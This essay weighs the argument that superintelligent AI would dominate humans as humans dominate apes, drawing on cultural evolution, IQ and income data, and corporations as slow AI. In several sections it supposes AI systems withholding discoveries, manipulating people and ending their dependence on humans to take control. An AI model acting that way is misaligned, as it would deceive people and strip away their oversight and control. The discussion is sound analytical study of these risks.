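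*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026) reports evidence that both species have some ability to reason about what they can't see, though only one of 12 apes succeeded in the first experiment. So apes reason better than people used to think, but humans still seem to reason much better individually, at least by adulthood. This is compatible with the cultural account, which holds that humans' better reasoning would not have brought them much power without culture.

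### Explorers who starved

Stranded explorers are a better test of that claim than toddlers, because they had adult brains and plenty of education but lacked the local culture. Henrich's best-known case is Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes 2016), a profile of Henrich that shares its title with his book, describes how Franklin set out in 1845 with two well-equipped ships. The ships got stuck in the ice of the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died. Inuit had lived comfortably in the region for generations, and their name for a nearby bay meant "lots of fat". They knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, and build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps. Nobody could have invented all of this in one lifetime, and Franklin's men had only three winters.

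Knowing how to hunt seals might not have been enough to feed the more than one hundred men of the Franklin expedition. Bayne (2020), in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, points out that the expedition had no interpreter and that the survivors marched along a coast with almost no people or game. The party was also larger than a typical Inuit settlement, which was already about as large as the land could support.

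Bayne's own example supports Henrich's point better. In 1829 John Ross and his nephew James took a party of 23 to an area near where Franklin's men later died. James spoke the local language, and they befriended a community of about a hundred Inuit. They acquired fur clothing, learned to trap animals, and obtained 2,800 salmon in one summer. All but three of the party survived four Arctic winters, longer than any other expedition of the period, though stores from an earlier shipwreck helped. But they never mastered building igloos, which James's guides could do in 30 to 45 minutes. There is no reason to think the Rosses were cleverer than Franklin's officers, and they survived largely because they could use what other people had already worked out.

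Henrich describes similar cases from warmer places. *Lost explorers*, a school lesson by Hanisch, retells one about explorers who died in the Australian outback around 1860. Local Aboriginal people knew how to catch the fish and remove the toxins from seeds before making bread.

Some of this knowledge is useful even though nobody understands it. People in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil bitter manioc, then leave it for two days before eating it. This removes cyanide that would otherwise build up in the body over years, but most of them have never seen cyanide poisoning and follow the recipe because it is the custom. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich told Patel that when manioc reached Africa without the recipe, people processed it badly and fell ill. Henrich thinks the recipe developed because people copied healthier and more successful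 families, including habits with no obvious link to health. If so, people gained part of their power over nature without anyone reasoning it out.

Populations can also lose technology without becoming less intelligent. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and fitted clothing, and were left with the simplest tool kit known among modern humans. Henrich attributes this to isolation, which left too few people to preserve every skill, though some researchers disagree. Neanderthals had larger brains than the humans who replaced them, but they lived in small, scattered groups. Henrich thinks the newcomers may have been less intelligent individually and won because more of them shared ideas. This is speculation, since brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and Henrich says nobody knows exactly what gave the newcomers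 their advantage.

The timing of human success fits the cultural account better. People with brains much like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000. Before anyone farmed, humans had spread to every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped to wipe out many large mammals. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, therefore overstates the case when he argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But most of the growth in human power since farming began has happened without any noticeable improvement in the brain.

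### Alice and Bob

Grace makes the same point by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and almost any information he wants. Bob is less intelligent than Alice but has far more power.

Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly from the intelligence of Alice and the many people who lived between her time and his. Bob also benefits from better coordination. Alice can hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes at most, while Bob has banks, instant messages and the internet. Even the things in his kitchen drawer took many people to perfect. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* notes that forks and paper clips evolved from a series of worse designs, and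 argues that a population with fairly weak individual intelligence can produce things that no single genius could invent.

Grace concludes that if the first AI system to reach the human level had only its intelligence, it would be in Alice's position. The most that Alice's kind of intelligence produces by itself is something like "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". If the system could also use modern knowledge and technology, it would be more like a very clever person today. If it were twice as intelligent as anyone else, it could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but its technology would not be twice as good.

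Grace thinks people who expect one such system to invent new weapons and take over are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. Something slightly cleverer than von Neumann should therefore not be able to do the same work alone in an afternoon.

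Grace accepts that a large population of AI systems is a different case. Suppose that a million copies of a system each work as well as a good human researcher but ten times as fast. Together they do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years, the copies could do that much work in 11 days. They would not have a bomb by then, because most of the people on the project built and ran factories, and much of the work had to wait for the factories to produce material. But such a population would be more like a country than like Alice, or even Bob.

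### The abilities that culture depends on

Alice and Bob have similar brains, so comparing them shows that culture makes an enormous difference to beings who can use it, but not that brains are unimportant. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes, but none of the chimpanzees grew up able to live as Bob does. Defenders of the ape comparison can therefore accept everything Henrich says about culture and reply that humans have culture because of how they think.

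Good evidence supports this reply. Some of it comes from Herrmann and colleagues themselves, who found that children were much better than apes at learning from a demonstration, which is a cognitive ability. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, children who watch someone use a tool copy both the actions and the result, whereas apes seem to attend mainly to the result. Copying the actions matters when nobody knows which steps are important, as with manioc.

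Individual reasoning matters too. In an experiment, Derex and Boyd (2015), *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs make virtual objects. Human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) gives a reason why individual reasoning and social learning are both necessary. Individuals who understand too little are wrong so often that copying them isn't worthwhile. The paper's simulations suggest that social learning becomes established only once individuals are reasonably capable, though it becomes less useful again if they can work out everything for themselves.

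The two abilities also seem to evolve together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared the two species in zoos and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Henrich and Muthukrishna think something similar happened to humans on a much larger scale. They estimate that the human line gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and argue that natural selection favoured these mainly for learning from and teaching others, not for solving problems individually.

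Culture also depends on conditions outside the brain. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, attribute much of it to the way hunter-gatherers live, because moving between camps and cooperating with non-relatives spreads ideas further. Henrich adds other conditions, including free hands, large groups, and a climate that changed too fast for genes to adapt but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay useful.

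The explanation premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Humans think differently from other apes, and they could not have become dominant without this difference, but it gave them great power only after many people had accumulated knowledge for a very long time. "Humans dominate because they are more intelligent" is roughly true of the species, but misleading if it suggests that one human could overcome nature alone, or that one very intelligent machine could overcome humanity.

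### Machines with a culture

This weaker premise, that humanity's advantage over other apes is collective, still gives reason to worry, because AI systems may have a collective advantage over humans. They don't have to repeat the 200,000 years humans spent accumulating knowledge. They can read a large part of what humans have written, and every copy of a trained system starts with everything the original learned. One system can also know a great deal about every field, so it may notice that a result in chemistry solves a problem in medicine, when human specialists might take years to hear of the result.

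Grace largely concedes this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. That might put them in a better position to compete with humans than if only individual intelligence mattered. She mostly objects to the idea that a few slightly superhuman systems would quickly take over, not to the idea that AI could ever be more powerful than people.

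Some knowledge may be harder for machines to acquire because people learn it through habit, apprenticeship and working beside others, and nobody has written all of it down. A factory contains knowledge that even its owner couldn't explain. AI systems could learn this too if they had the same opportunities as people, but their power would then depend on money, legal rights and what people let them do.

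A million copies of one system would also differ from a human society, because they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that new ideas come largely from combining old ones, so a population needs people who know different things and think in different ways. They cite a study of American patents by Winkler and colleagues, which found that people with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in more diverse counties. A million copies might do as much work as one scientist could in a million years, but have fewer new ideas than a million different scientists would.

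Instant sharing can also be a disadvantage. If everyone adopts the first decent solution, nobody develops the alternative that would have been better in the end. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century after Henry Ford introduced the Model T. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, too, the most inventive groups were large but only partly connected. A society of copies would face this problem, but it is not very hard to fix. Developers could train systems on different material, mix models from several companies, and let teams work separately before comparing results.

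Humans and AI systems can use the same culture, which is a bigger difference from the apes' situation. Chimpanzees gained nothing from human science because they couldn't understand any of it. If AI systems discover new medicines or better materials, people can use them, and Grace sees no reason why moderately superhuman systems would build up a private stock of knowledge. Shared knowledge would leave humans much better off than apes as long as people could still understand and use the discoveries. This is less reassuring if AI systems come to make nearly all the discoveries, or if they have reasons to withhold some of them.

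### From a small step in brains to a large step in power

Bostrom's comparison of Kanzi and Witten makes it tempting to infer that another small increase in intelligence beyond the human level would bring another huge increase in power.

The first step may not have been small. A threefold increase in brain size is a large change, even if the genetic changes behind it were simple. The more serious problem is that small changes can have large effects at one point and modest effects everywhere else.

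A simple model of culture illustrates this. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the previous one knew and adds *a* new ideas of its own. If *r* is less than 1, the stock of knowledge eventually settles where losses equal gains:

stock of knowledge = *a* / (1 − *r*)

A species that passes on half of its knowledge each generation ends up with two generations' worth of ideas. One that passes on 90% ends up with ten, and one that passes on 99% ends up with a hundred. The small improvement in copying from 90% to 99% therefore makes the species ten times as knowledgeable, whereas doubling the number of new ideas per generation only doubles its knowledge. Real cultures are more complicated, partly because old ideas help people have new ones. Still, the model shows how humans could know far more than apes while being only slightly better at learning from each other.

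AI can't gain the same advantage over humans that humans gained over other apes by accumulating culture. With writing, libraries and computers, humans already lose little of their most important knowledge, so a perfect memory alone would give a machine little advantage. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concludes that AI could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't, and the only difference left is speed.

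But a large enough advantage in speed might be enough to make AI powerful, which is also the usual reply to Deutsch. In the model, greater speed is like a much larger *a*, since a big, fast population of machines would add far more ideas in a year than humans could. That would be a good reason to expect AI to become powerful, but it depends on the number and speed of the machines and doesn't show that a system slightly more intelligent than a person would be vastly more powerful.

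Supporting that conclusion would take more than one example of a small increase in intelligence leading to a great increase in power. The original post points out that chimpanzees don't control leopards, even though chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, and other animals provide few better examples. AI could provide some. Researchers could give successive models the same tools, number of copies and running time, and measure how much each model achieves in research or in competition with the others. If small gains in ability kept producing very large gains in results, the inference would look much stronger. If results improved only gradually, most of the danger would have to come from scale, speed and access.

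It would also help to find an ability that humans lack entirely, as other apes lack cumulative culture. Copying skills directly from one mind to another may be one, since people have to teach each other slowly and imperfectly. Researchers could test how much it matters by giving a group of AI systems and a group of human experts the same starting knowledge and letting both work on a new problem for a long time. They would mainly need to check whether the AI group kept building on its own discoveries without human help, and whether its lead over the experts kept growing or levelled off.

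## Individuals and species that are more intelligent but do not rule

If greater intelligence reliably brought power, there should be more examples of this than humans and gorillas. Critics say the ape comparison "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also prove something plainly false. They argue that many animals and people are more intelligent than their neighbours but have no control over them.

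### Elephants, chimpanzees and plants

Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and do not obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do. AI Impacts makes the same point with moths. Elephants are clearly far more intelligent than gnats. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, while a fruit fly, which is roughly the size of a gnat, has about 140,000, though neuron count is a crude measure of intelligence.

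Elephants and gnats barely compete, so perhaps elephants have no reason to rule gnats. Carlsmith gives an example closer to the case of humans and apes. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. If chimpanzees wanted to get rid of the mice in their forest, they would not know how to start. Humans can do it in some places. By 2014, Australian teams had killed every mouse, rat and rabbit on Macquarie Island, south of Tasmania. But nobody could do the same in London, and Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits. Mosquitoes, for example, still kill about 600,000 people a year by spreading malaria.

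Humans have power over gorillas partly for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Gorillas are large, few and easy to find, and a female has a baby only about every four years, whereas a mouse can have several litters a year. Humans breed slowly, like gorillas, but they are numerous and live almost everywhere, like mice. So even if a superintelligence were as far ahead of humans as humans are of gorillas, humans might be harder to control than gorillas are.

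Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reject the stronger claim that more intelligent species naturally cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. They know of no species except humans that has done this. As an example of the reverse, they cite the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped cause a mass extinction that destroyed three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, rather than through a battle for dominance.

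The example of Devonian plants is a good reply to anyone who thinks the most intelligent species wins at evolution. But the ape comparison only requires that intelligence can bring control, and the plants controlled nothing, since plants don't want anything. The example is still not very reassuring, because it means that one kind of organism can destroy others without being intelligent or having power over them.

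### Survival and control

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, judges intelligence by how long species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only after the impact.

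Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is somewhat unfair, because they are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Primates as a group have existed for at least 55 million years. Klotz also acknowledges survivorship bias, since long-lasting unintelligent lineages are easy to find and the many that died out are no longer here. Klotz takes seriously the objection that intelligence might prevent some extinctions, but replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself. The closest demonstration was in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

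A more important problem is that surviving is different from being in control, and Klotz accepts that humans dominate the planet. Companies catch hundreds of thousands of horseshoe crabs a year and drain some of their blood, which drug makers use to check vaccines for bacterial toxins. Having survived for 450 million years doesn't help the crabs avoid this. Likewise, a machine that controlled humanity for only a century before breaking down could still do permanent harm.

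If Klotz is right that intelligence tends to endanger whoever has it, that is another reason to worry about superintelligence. Klotz argues that even a system whose goals matched human ones could create dangers it failed to foresee. But this argument differs from the ape comparison because it doesn't depend on one species having power over another.

### Intelligence, income and office

Grace writes that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The same range appears in Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), a press release about a study of 7,403 Americans. In the study, each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, but IQ was not strongly related to total wealth.

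*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky 2007), the published version of the study, gives $234 as the lower figure. This raises the bottom of Grace's range to about $7,000, which makes little difference to her point. The estimates control for various other factors, and if these include things that intelligence helps people to get, such as education, the estimates leave out part of its effect. The simple correlation between intelligence and later income in the same data was 0.30, according to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, so differences in measured intelligence account for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in income.

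Grace also says that elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly all men at about age 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores to election records. On average, male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the mean for all men, and male members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so family privilege doesn't fully explain the difference. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists scored higher than mayors, though most have much less public power.

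A small shift in the average score can make a large difference to people's chances of being in parliament. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and vary as much among members of parliament as among other men. A man with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would then be about five times (e^(0.84 × 2)) as likely to be in parliament as a man with an IQ of 100. "Slight" therefore understates the advantage. But Sweden has about 200,000 people in the top 2% for intelligence and 349 seats in parliament, so almost none of them are members.

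Business is similar. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests and found that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability but the top 0.1% of the population for income. They also combined cognitive ability with height and traits such as emotional stability. For every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination than the median large-company chief executive but did not run a large company during the seven years of the study.

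Some of these people may not have wanted the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and colleagues suspect that many of the most intelligent people think the pay isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. Someone who became a professor because they wanted to study beetles is not an example of intelligence failing to bring power. The same point weakens Grace's remark that Mensa, a society for people in the top 2% by IQ, is not a major force in the world, since most people join to meet other members rather than to gain power. The data on how often intelligent people hold high positions don't show how often they would if they all tried.

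Grace also observes that writers, songwriters and comedians sometimes become very successful by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. One might expect the opposite if intelligence were so useful for strategy. Grace allows that this may just reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners. The pattern also doesn't fit the very richest people well, since several of them, including Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang, studied computer science or engineering and then founded technology companies.

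### Whether humans are too similar to be a fair test

Defenders of the ape comparison can reply that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so comparing a senator with a plumber would show little about a mind far beyond either. In the same way, comparing basketball players whose heights differ by a centimetre would show little about how much height matters.

The human figures shouldn't be extended far beyond the human range, because IQ scores rank people against one another and a score of 1,100 doesn't mean anything. At $616 a point, a machine 1,000 IQ points above average would earn an extra $616,000 a year, about as much as a very well-paid American surgeon, but this is not an estimate of what a superintelligence could achieve.

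Grace denies that humans are nearly identical, and uses chess to argue that they vary a great deal. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 rating points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at somewhere between 400 and 2,800. These figures are very rough because, she says, she relies on guesses from a chess question-and-answer site. If "amateur" means the worst human players, the human range covers 83% of the distance from random play to the world champion on the lower guess and 42% on the higher one. The 2,000-point gap is plausible for tournament players, since Magnus Carlsen's highest rating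 was 2,882 and the official list used to go down to 1,000.

Grace also argues from the history of computer chess. She says that programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not match the world champion until 1997. The earliest programs were very weak, and none won a tournament game against a human until 1967. Even counting from then, programs took 30 years to cross the human range, which suggests that the range is not tiny.

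Still, chess ratings mostly reflect practice. A champion and a beginner may have had similar abilities before either learned the game, and a chimpanzee can't learn it at all. Almost every human child learns a language, and no other ape has come close to matching them. So humans differ widely in the skills they have acquired, but perhaps much less in the capacity to learn that separates them from other apes. Grace's chess figures therefore do little to refute the claim that the human range is narrow.

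But the narrow range of human intelligence would not explain Grace's elephant example, so defenders of the argument need another explanation for it. The gap in intelligence between elephants and gnats is far wider than the gap between any two people, yet elephants have no control over gnats.

### Intelligent rivals

Intelligence may also bring people less power than one would expect because their rivals are intelligent too. In a town of 10,000 adults, about 230 have an IQ above 130, but only one of them can be mayor at a time. When the leading candidates are about equally able, other things decide who wins, such as money, loyalty or luck. People can also use other people's intelligence. Mayors, for example, can take advice from lawyers who are more intelligent than they are.

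A superintelligence without equals would be in a very different position from a bright person among other bright people. This difference would matter less if several companies built systems of similar ability with conflicting aims, because each system would have rivals that could detect its plans.

Rivalry among superintelligent AIs might help humans, but it need not give them control. Humans have always been rivals of one another, and the most that gorillas have gained from this is some protection from poachers.

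### A threshold with one known example

The best explanation for why more intelligent animals don't rule less intelligent ones is that intelligence brings little control until a species passes some threshold. Below it, greater intelligence may help an animal find food or avoid predators, but it doesn't let the species reshape its environment or decide what happens to other species. Cumulative culture is a plausible threshold. Elephants and chimpanzees have not reached it, which would explain why they don't rule gnats or mice.

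Human prehistory gives this idea some support. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly two thirds the size of a modern human's and spread from Africa to Indonesia. But early humans, including *Homo erectus*, made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years. A species just below the threshold might well do this, because it could make good tools but not keep improving them.

Humans are the only species known to have passed the threshold and gained control over most others. Language, skilful hands, large groups and careful copying all developed in this one line of descent, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Neanderthals make the threshold harder to locate. Either they were below it, which would mean a species can be very much like modern humans and still not reach it, or they were above it and died out anyway.

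Because only one species rules, defenders of the argument also risk saying that any intelligent animal that doesn't rule must be below the threshold. No example could then count against the explanation premise. To avoid this, they have to define the threshold without mentioning power. Cumulative culture would work as the threshold, because researchers can check whether a species builds on its own discoveries without knowing what it controls.

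But the threshold reply weakens the transfer premise even as it protects the explanation premise. Humans are already above the threshold. If gorillas are at humans' mercy because they are below it, their situation is evidence about what happens when only one side has passed it. A superintelligence and humans would both have passed it. The table takes cumulative culture as the threshold:

| More intelligent | Less intelligent | Gap | Which have passed the threshold | Control over the less intelligent |
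|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Gnats | Very large | Neither | None |
| Chimpanzees | Mice | Large | Neither | None |
| People with an IQ of 130 | People with an IQ of 100 | Small | Both | Little, though they have higher incomes and better chances of office |
| Humans | Gorillas | Large | Humans only | A great deal |
| A superintelligence | Humans | Very large | Both | Unknown |

No observed case involves a large gap in intelligence between two sides that have both passed the threshold. To extend the argument from apes to machines, defenders must add either that there is another threshold above the human level or that control keeps growing with intelligence beyond the first one. Nobody has observed another threshold. The figures for income and holding office give some support to the second claim, but they cover a narrow range of intelligence and the effects are modest.

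Adults and small children are perhaps the closest human example of a large gap in intelligence. Adults control small children, but they are also stronger, own the house and have the law on their side. A child monarch is a better test, because the child has the highest legal position in the country. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his mother and her chief minister governed in his name. They didn't have to outwit him, since everyone expected a regent to rule until he was older. Still, his title gave him little control while only other people understood the decisions.

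## Whether the argument would also condemn corporations and states

Companies and states may already be much more capable than any human. No single person could design an airliner or run a national health service, but organisations routinely do both. They also have aims that differ from most people's, and they try to gain power. If being more intelligent than humans were enough to make something an existential risk, Walmart and the French government would already be existential risks.

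### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI system"

Grace makes this objection by taking an argument for existential risk from AI and rewriting it about corporations. The original is longer than the ape comparison because it includes claims about what AI systems would want. She thinks that only a few details fail to carry over, such as how training shapes an AI's goals, and that they don't seem essential. Taken step by step, the result is more mixed:

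| Step | Applied to AI | Applied to corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Having goals | Systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will build them | Holds: investors want companies that pursue profit, and companies that make none usually close |
| Having bad goals | Nobody knows how to give a system safe goals, so what it wants will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe | Partly holds: nobody can write human values into a company charter, but companies usually profit by selling people things they want |
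| Taking control | Such systems could take the future from humans, either quickly or by slowly gaining money and influence | Mostly fails: companies have far more money and influence than most individuals, but have not taken control from humanity |

One of her examples applies to companies almost unchanged. In it, an AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well for a time, then use its growing influence in ways that blatantly harm society. Many people already say that companies use their influence this way.

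Grace accepts that the rewritten argument points to real problems with corporations. But people don't generally expect those problems to kill everyone, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, and it may go wrong in the same place for AI. In that case, she expects a world with powerful AI to be something like the present one. Large systems would do things no individual could, and would seek power and cause trouble, but people and other organisations would contain it.

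### How intelligent an organisation is

One could reply that companies are not superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together.

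According to AISafety.info, companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but none qualifies. Bostrom's definition, as given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. "Current" means the early twenty-first century, so a collective superintelligence would have to be far more capable than today's companies and states.

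The definition excludes Walmart but doesn't explain why Walmart is less dangerous than a superintelligence would be. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, comes closer by considering which tasks organisations do well. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it would probably not have played much better than the best player among its employees, and would have lost to the world champion.

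Arbital also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Kasparov won, but the game is weaker support than it seems. It lasted four months, and Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. The voters usually followed the advice of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was far below Kasparov's level, though stronger players and chess programs helped with the analysis. The team had a day for each move, so many people could examine different possibilities. Good organisation can therefore make a group better than its members even at some tasks that seem to need a single mind.

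Organisations can't gain speed in the same way. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the limit:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that has to happen in sequence)

If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even a million workers can finish it at most ten times faster than one. A single worker who thinks a thousand times faster does all the thinking in a thousandth of the time, including the parts that can't be divided. Companies are often slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but any thinking the company did about theft went into its procedures, perhaps over months or years.

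Companies are not especially good at strategy either. Arbital points out that a person can often see a better way for a company to achieve its aims. This makes companies easier to resist, because outsiders can usually understand what a company is doing and think of a response, which gorillas can't do with humans.

Defenders of the ape comparison can't dismiss an ability just because it is collective, since humans' power over apes came largely from sharing knowledge. But they can point out that humanity has much more collective ability than any company. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. It can be far more capable than any one of its customers and still be less capable than all of them together.

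### Why no organisation has taken over

Some people who replied to Grace argue that companies have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because they contain few people and become harder to coordinate as they grow. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand. Managers reduce the number of conversations, but the people at the top then depend on reports from subordinates who want promotions or shorter hours as well as higher profits.

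This reply is weaker for states. China and India each contain about a sixth of humanity, and the United States and Russia each have thousands of nuclear warheads. Other states have stopped those that tried to expand, which is largely why no state rules the world. Arbital similarly says that rivals, governments and public opinion restrain companies. The people who run a company also have their own reasons for caution. For example, they would go to prison for having a rival's chief executive murdered, while most of the benefit would go to the company.

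A company can take over a large territory when these checks are weak. By 1803 the English East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, and went on to rule most of India. Millions of people may have died in the Bengal famine of 1770, during which the company kept collecting taxes. Company rule ended only in 1858, when the British state took over after a large rebellion. The company gained power through guns, credit and local allies, so its history supports the claim that organisations can be dangerous more than the claim that intelligence brings power.

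Carlsmith argues that human organisations also differ from AI because, although they are much more capable than individuals at some tasks, human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them. Neither would be true of a company without humans. Carlsmith therefore counts companies and nations as human, but notes that this doesn't make them harmless. Arbital argues that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people, who might balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips.

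States depend on their members in the same way. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. The Soviet state could have made a catastrophic mistake, but the warning had to go through a person who doubted it and didn't want a nuclear war.

Having human members makes corporations and states much less of an extinction risk, but it protects people less well against other harms. Employees have a strong reason to stop a plan that would kill them, but they often go along with plans that hurt only outsiders. Tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that smoking causes cancer, even after their own researchers had concluded that it does. And if a state set up a permanent worldwide tyranny, the people running it might do very well, so the fact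 that they were human would do little to protect everyone else.

### What the argument has to add

Grace anticipates such replies, and argues that if corporations are safe because they are made of humans, or are not intelligent or coherent enough, then the argument about AI has to include these conditions so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. The amended transfer premise would be roughly that a system would gain power over humans if it were far more capable than humanity as a whole, could act as a unit, didn't need humans to carry out its plans, and had no rivals that could stop it.

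Defenders can answer that the ape comparison already implied some of this. Loggers don't depend on gorillas' labor, so gorillas can't stop the logging by refusing to work. On this reading, "more intelligent than us" was shorthand for a separate kind of being that is more intelligent than us and can manage without us.

The apes also show that the argument doesn't need the added condition that the stronger side acts as a unit. Humans decide what happens to gorillas even though they have never acted as a unit towards them. Poor coordination on the stronger side matters only when the weaker side could resist. So the main difference between a company's power over people and humanity's power over apes is that a company can't do anything without the people it might harm.

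Anyone who gives this answer concedes most of Grace's point, because being more intelligent than humans doesn't imply being able to manage without them. A superintelligence in a data centre that people own, power and repair would start out depending on humans, as Walmart does. Defenders can reply that it would soon end that dependence. Arbital suggests that it might invent technology that let it ignore everyone else, or manipulate people with superhuman skill. Corporations are no evidence either way, since none of them has that kind of intelligence. But the reply adds a claim that the short version of the argument leaves out, about how much a very intelligent system could achieve from a weak starting position.

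### Companies as slow AI

Some critics think the argument is right about corporations. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. He then realised that companies already behave this way. Their managers are presumably capable of asking, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

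In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs that people invented between 1553 and 1844. Whatever a company sells, it has to bring in money or it will fail, and companies sometimes change their surroundings to keep the money coming. Carmakers, for instance, paid lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars over trams and buses. Stross says that cars and the industries around them kill about one and a quarter million people a year. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk approvingly and added that tech billionaires were projecting their fears about their own businesses onto computers.

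Neither writer thinks people should worry about superintelligent AI. Chiang was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. But AI can be dangerous even if companies are too. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, compares his reasoning to saying that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant on Earth because stars are the real fusion power plants.

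If anything, the two writers' examples support the stakes premise. People created powerful organisations with simple goals, and these organisations became hard to correct once they were rich enough to influence the law. Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to give AI human goals when society has failed to give them to companies. Governments do correct companies eventually, but it can take decades. Companies began selling leaded petrol for cars in 1923, despite warnings that lead is poisonous, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. Humanity could survive a mistake that took 98 years to fix because the harm built up slowly. It might not have that long to correct a system that acted much faster than a company.

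Stross also notes that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lasted about 60 years in the 1950s but now lasts less than 20, mostly because companies buy one another. Such short lifespans make it hard for any one company to dominate the world permanently. But he worries more about the whole system of competing companies, which nobody controls and which survives when any one of them fails.

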